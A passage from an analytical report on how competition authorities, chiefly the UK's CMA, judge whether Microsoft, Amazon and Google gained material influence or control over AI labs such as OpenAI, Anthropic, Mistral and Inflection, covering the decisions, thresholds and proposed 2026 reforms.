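Both starting figures are invented. If the public would have found out in four out of five cases, the answer would be 17%, so most of the disagreement should be about how visible such influence is.

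A partner could influence a lab without sending it any messages. If Anthropic's managers dropped a plan because they expected Amazon to dislike it, even a court with access to every email between the companies might see no sign of it.

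## When competition authorities treat influence as control

Competition authorities can demand documents that outsiders rarely see. Between 2023 and 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined four partnerships between large technology companies and AI labs, and one deal in which Microsoft hired most of a start-up's staff. None of the companies had bought a whole lab, so the CMA had to decide whether they had gained enough influence for the deals to count as mergers. It found that Microsoft had a great deal of influence over OpenAI but concluded that it had no power to review that partnership.

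### Three levels of control

Authorities review mergers because two companies with the same owner may stop competing with each other. A company can also weaken a competitor without owning it, so UK merger law covers lesser degrees of control. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes three levels of control. The first two examples below are hypothetical.

| Level | What the larger company can do | Example |
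|---|---|---|
| Material influence | Affect the smaller company's policy | A holder of 26% of the votes blocks a resolution that needs 75% |
| De facto control | Decide the policy in practice | A holder of 40% wins every vote because many other shareholders never take part |
| Legal control | Decide the policy by right | Google owns DeepMind |

"Policy" here means how a company behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial aims. The CMA can review a deal when one company first gains material influence over another, and again if the first company later moves up to a higher level of control. No sharp line separates the levels, so a partner can have a high degree of material influence without having de facto control.

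The deal must also have enough connection with the UK. In 2024 this meant that either the smaller company had UK turnover above £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some product or service in the country. The CMA normally has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, counted from completion or from when the main facts became known, whichever is later.

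The European Union uses a higher threshold, "decisive influence". An investor has it if it can, on a lasting basis, impose or block strategic decisions such as the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers. Vetoes that only protect the value of an investment do not count. *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Willkie, notes that many other countries also use this threshold. A partnership can therefore count as a merger under UK rules but not under EU rules.

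### What counts as evidence

According to Willkie, a stake of 25% or more is generally enough for material influence, and a smaller one can be enough when combined with something else, such as a board seat. A shareholder with more than 25% can block special resolutions, which are the most important shareholder decisions and need 75% of the votes cast. A smaller shareholder can also block them if turnout is low enough. If only 60% of all votes are cast, for example, just over 15% of all votes is enough.

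The CMA also considers an investor's expertise and standing, because other shareholders may follow the advice of a company that knows the industry well. It may consider whether managers avoid a strategy because they expect it to cause conflict with an investor. In principle, UK law therefore covers influence that leaves no written record, though proving it would be very hard.

Competition authorities can also count supply contracts and funding as sources of influence. Microsoft invested €15 million in the French lab Mistral in February 2024, and Mistral agreed to buy computing from Microsoft's cloud and sell its models there. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) says that a computing contract could create material influence if it made a lab so dependent that the supplier could affect the lab's commercial policy. The CMA looked for exclusivity and for terms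 that limited how the lab could sell its technology, and it applied the same reasoning to contracts for selling models through a cloud.

Mistral was an easy case. Microsoft's investment would convert into less than 1% of the company, and Microsoft had no board seat or veto. Microsoft supplied a fairly modest share of Mistral's computing power, and Mistral also sold its models through Amazon and on its own platform.

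The CMA's dependency test gave no figure for how much dependence is too much, and MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* complained that the test was so vague that it could make almost any large technology company's stake in an AI developer look suspect. But the CMA went on to apply the test cautiously. Of the four partnerships it examined, it found material influence only in the one where Microsoft had already admitted to it.

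| Deal and date of decision | Question | Finding | Reason the CMA went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral, May 2024 | Did Microsoft gain material influence? | No | Tiny stake and no dependence |
| Microsoft–Inflection, September 2024 | Did hiring the team and licensing the technology amount to a merger? | Yes | Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon–Anthropic, September 2024 | Did Amazon gain material influence? | Undecided | Anthropic had too little UK business |
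| Alphabet–Anthropic, November 2024 | Did Google gain material influence? | No | No votes or board role, and Anthropic had other suppliers |
| Microsoft–OpenAI, March 2025 | Did Microsoft move up from material influence to de facto control? | No | Its material influence dated from 2019, too long ago to review |

### Google and Amazon at Anthropic

The CMA's decisions name the holders of some rights that the FTC staff study described without naming the companies. Google had a right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). This right was in a side letter, a private agreement that the companies first signed in October 2022 and last revised in August 2024.

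Amazon had a similar right. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* also describes a "right of first notification" if control of Anthropic might change hands, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer within a set time. Such a right can deter other bidders, who may not want to spend months preparing an offer that Amazon is free to beat. Amazon therefore had some influence over who might own Anthropic, even though it had no vote. The published summary does not show whether Amazon kept the right after Anthropic's stock-market listing.

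In Google's case, the CMA accepted that consultation rights could in principle give an investor influence. It thought they were unlikely to do so here because other investors held the same or similar rights and might want different things from Anthropic. It reasoned the same way about Google's knowledge of the industry, which Amazon shared. As far as Anthropic knew, no trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust had ever worked at Google. Anthropic bought computing and raised money from several companies, and its contracts did not require Google's consent to any course of action.

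The CMA also read many of the two companies' internal documents. The companies were in frequent contact, mostly about technical matters, and the CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy. This is the best available evidence that Google was not steering Anthropic in 2024, but it is now two years old, and Google has since invested many times more money in Anthropic.

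The CMA assessed each partner separately, which is a weakness in its reasoning. Amazon and Google disagree about whose chips Anthropic should use, but both sell computing and build competing models. Neither would welcome Anthropic designing its own chips or selling more of its models directly to customers. If Anthropic held back from these moves because it needed both companies, neither would have material influence by itself, and UK law would combine their influence only if they acted together.

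The CMA closed the Amazon case on the narrower ground that it lacked jurisdiction. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the two companies did not together supply a quarter of any product or service in the UK, so the CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon's partnership with AI firm Anthropic* is therefore a slightly misleading headline. Amazon's statement was more exact, since it welcomed the CMA's acknowledgement that it lacked jurisdiction.

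### Why Microsoft's influence over OpenAI escaped review

Microsoft accepted during the inquiry that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The timeline from the CMA's decision shows why this did not lead to a review.

| Date | Event | CMA's response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | Sees no reason to investigate, since AI is at an early stage and OpenAI sells nothing in the UK |
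| February 2023 | Microsoft sends a briefing on its new agreement with OpenAI, which includes a $10 billion investment | Declines to investigate, because Microsoft probably already had material influence |
| December 2023 | Microsoft has just helped Sam Altman return as chief executive | Begins examining whether Microsoft now has de facto control |
| March 2025 | The companies have loosened their exclusive computing contract | Decides that Microsoft still has only material influence |

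By 2023 the CMA was years too late to review the influence that Microsoft had gained in 2019. It could act only if Microsoft had since reached the next level of control, which requires the ability to decide a company's policy. Microsoft's influence could therefore grow a great deal between 2019 and 2025 without giving the CMA new grounds to act.

The partnership was too old to review by the time it mattered, but acting in 2019 would probably not have worked either. OpenAI had negligible UK sales, so the partnership would almost certainly have failed the turnover test, and it would have been hard to find a product that both companies supplied. Parliament has since narrowed this gap by adding a test for deals in which one company is already very large in the UK. The test can apply even if the other company sells nothing there, as long as it has some connection with the country.

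There was considerable evidence that Microsoft influenced OpenAI. The CMA found that Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to put pressure on OpenAI, and could also use its control of computing to do so. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with another company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company built its own product using OpenAI's API. The published decision leaves out Microsoft's answer, so it is not certain that Microsoft stopped the collaboration. Apple approached OpenAI in the same period, and Microsoft seems to have been content for the two to make a deal.

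OpenAI changed its account during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to "five critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these possible levers. The companies had the details removed from the published text. By then OpenAI was planning a restructuring that needed Microsoft's agreement, so it stood to gain from a regulator's attention to Microsoft. Microsoft lost little by admitting to influence that was too old to review.

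Other evidence suggested that OpenAI was independent of Microsoft. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, partly from new investors, and borrowed from banks. It decided for itself which models to develop. The CMA judged that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in Altman's return. It thought Altman might not have got the job back without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's managers and staff had each played an important part.

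Microsoft seems partly responsible for its own surprise at the dismissal. The 2019 and 2021 agreements gave it the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. It never used that right, and the January 2023 agreement, ten months before the dismissal, no longer included it.

The CMA relied heavily on recent changes, above all the January 2025 agreement that let OpenAI buy more computing elsewhere. If it had decided a year earlier, while Microsoft was still the only supplier, the result might have been closer. *Open and shut*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, observes that the partnership changed during the 15-month inquiry, and perhaps in response to it. If so, the inquiry reduced Microsoft's influence without a finding against the company. OpenAI's need for more computing than Microsoft could supply would explain the changes equally well.

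Some critics argued that government pressure to put economic growth first may have shaped the outcome, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The government had forced out the CMA's chair only weeks before. TechRadar also points out that the decision came a day after the inquiry began, but the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the regulator had been inviting comments since December 2023 and formally launched the case on 4 March 2025, once it was ready to close it. Political pressure may have played some part, but the decision can be explained without it, because de facto control is a high bar and OpenAI was visibly making deals that Microsoft did not want.

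The CMA added that its decision "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise". Its review ended before it assessed whether the partnership harmed competition.

### Hiring a start-up's team

Microsoft's earlier influence over OpenAI had one legal consequence, in a separate case involving Inflection, the maker of a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology.

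The CMA treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, although Inflection survived as a separate company. It reasoned in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* that AI technology soon becomes obsolete unless someone keeps developing it, so the team is the core of the business. The licence let the same people continue their plans for consumer products inside Microsoft. The CMA also wrote that hiring a team with the right know-how might count as a merger even if the buyer acquired no other assets.

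The deal also had to meet a size threshold. The CMA found that Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. It included ChatGPT in Microsoft's share because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Inflection added less than five percentage points. Without ChatGPT, by far the most popular chatbot, Microsoft would probably have been well below the threshold, and the CMA might have had no case.

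It then cleared the deal at the first stage because Pi had few users and competitors could easily copy its features, including the emotional intelligence that set it apart. The decision was still a warning to larger companies, because the same reasoning could justify blocking a deal that removed a stronger start-up.

The European Commission also thought that the Inflection deal was a merger, but it could not review the deal by itself because Inflection's sales were too small. Seven EU countries had asked it to take the case. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024, in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina, that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. Germany's competition authority later found that the deal was a merger but that it could not review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

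In the United States, the FTC reportedly looked into the Inflection deal and Amazon's similar deal with Adept, and the Justice Department reportedly looked into Google's deal with Character.AI. Such deals appeal to large companies partly because they can close quickly, whereas a start-up's best researchers may leave if an ordinary acquisition spends a year under review. But that speed also means the start-up may stop competing before an authority can act.

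### The European Commission and the US agencies

The European Commission asked whether Microsoft had gained lasting control of OpenAI. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in June 2024 that it had not, so EU merger rules did not apply. This is consistent with the British decision because the EU test is higher than the British one. Vestager added that the Commission would ask the companies more about their exclusivity terms. It could examine those terms under the rules against harmful agreements and abuse of a dominant position, which do not require one company to control another.

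US merger law has no equivalent of material influence. The Clayton Act forbids buying any part of a company's shares if the purchase may substantially lessen competition, with an exception for purely passive investments. US authorities can therefore challenge a small stake without proving control. But they must show that the stake will probably harm competition, which is difficult when the company receiving the money is growing as fast as OpenAI or Anthropic.

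The FTC's commissioners disagreed about how far to go in predicting such harm. All five voted in January 2025 to release the staff study of AI partnerships, but Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented in part. They supported publishing what staff had learned but objected to the part about how the partnerships might harm competition in future. Their objection has some force, since staff had not carried out a full economic analysis, but it does not affect the study's facts about contracts. Microsoft responded that its partnership had helped create one of the world's most successful AI start-ups and prompted a wave of investment.

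In November 2024, the Justice Department asked the court in its case against Google's search monopoly to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies that could compete with search, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic asked to keep Google's investment and argued that a forced sale would help its larger competitors. In March 2025, the department dropped the demand, saying it could have unintended consequences for a changing industry, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

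Judge Amit Mehta's September 2025 ruling left Google's existing stakes alone. Mehta was struck by how much money had been invested in generative AI, and wrote that its developers were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. This supports the view that investment in AI labs can create competition for the largest companies. But the case was about search, and Mehta did not have to decide whether Google's stake in Anthropic let it restrain a competitor.

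### Proposed changes to the UK test in 2026

In January 2026 the British government proposed to make the UK test more predictable by limiting what the CMA could consider. Mondaq's *UK Antitrust Regime Set For Further Reform As Government Pushes Growth Agenda* lists the proposed factors for material influence and de facto control:

- a shareholding or voting rights above a threshold, for example 15%, or a smaller holding combined with another factor
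- seats on the board or the right to appoint directors
- special votes or vetoes over strategic decisions
- access to confidential strategic information
- commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements

The closed list would still have covered most of what gives partners influence over AI labs, including computing contracts and information rights. It leaves out an investor's expertise and standing, so the CMA might have lost one of the grounds it considered in Google's case. But the CMA supported the list in its response to the government, *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, and wanted no other factors added.

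In May the government announced a bill to make these changes, but Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026), a law firm's note of 10 November, reports that the new prime minister's team appears to have shelved it. The CMA therefore keeps its wide discretion, although Travers Smith expects the authority to use it more cautiously.

Anthropic would almost certainly now meet the turnover test that ended the Amazon case. The threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025, but Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster. If only 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from British customers, that would be $163 million, or about £120 million, in six months.

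The CMA would still need a recent change in influence. Google bought more Anthropic shares in November 2026, which would normally give the CMA until about March 2027 to refer that purchase for an in-depth investigation. But these shares carry no votes, and the CMA would have to explain why they gave Google an influence it lacked in 2024. Amazon could use Microsoft's answer and argue that any influence it has began in 2023 and so isn't a recent change, since the CMA left that question open.

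### Influence through supply and contracts

The CMA's decisions only partly support critics' frequent complaint that authorities applying these tests look for votes and board seats and overlook computing. The CMA examined computing and the terms for selling a lab's technology in every partnership where it reached a view on influence. It based its finding that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI largely on Microsoft's funding, computing and commercial rights.

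Timing is a bigger problem than evidence. Merger law depends on an event, such as a share purchase or a new contract, that raises one company's level of control over another. Dependence on a supplier can grow without such an event. A lab may sign a modest contract, rewrite its software for the supplier's chips, and find five years later that it cannot leave, even though no single step would have looked like a merger.

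Under these tests, authorities can also treat powerful rights as routine. An ordinary investor's veto, for example, is worth much more to a partner that also sells computing. The CMA described Microsoft's formal rights at OpenAI as mostly typical investor protections. These protections apparently included the right to approve a restructuring, since the CMA noted OpenAI's complaint that Microsoft had an incentive to use such a protection to gain influence. Seven months after the decision, Microsoft approved the restructuring in a deal that also brought it a large cloud contract.

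In The Independent, Amazon replied to such criticism by saying that investing in Anthropic helps new companies enter the market and compete. There is a lot of truth in this. OpenAI could not have paid for its early supercomputers without Microsoft, and Anthropic would have struggled to challenge OpenAI without Amazon and Google. If authorities had banned such stakes in 2019 or 2023, Google might face weaker competition today.

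But the benefit comes from money and computing, and a lab can receive both without accepting exclusivity or needing its partner's consent to work with others. Authorities would do better to challenge those terms than the investments. The EU's approach of examining exclusivity separately from control seems the most promising, because it doesn't depend on when the influence began. In the OpenAI case, the companies removed most of the restrictive terms themselves in October 2025 and April 2026.

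A competition authority wants to know whether customers will have fewer choices, higher prices or worse products, and none of these tests covers whether a lab operates safely. If Amazon pressed Anthropic to release a model before Anthropic had finished testing it, customers would get a new product sooner, and the CMA might have no objection.
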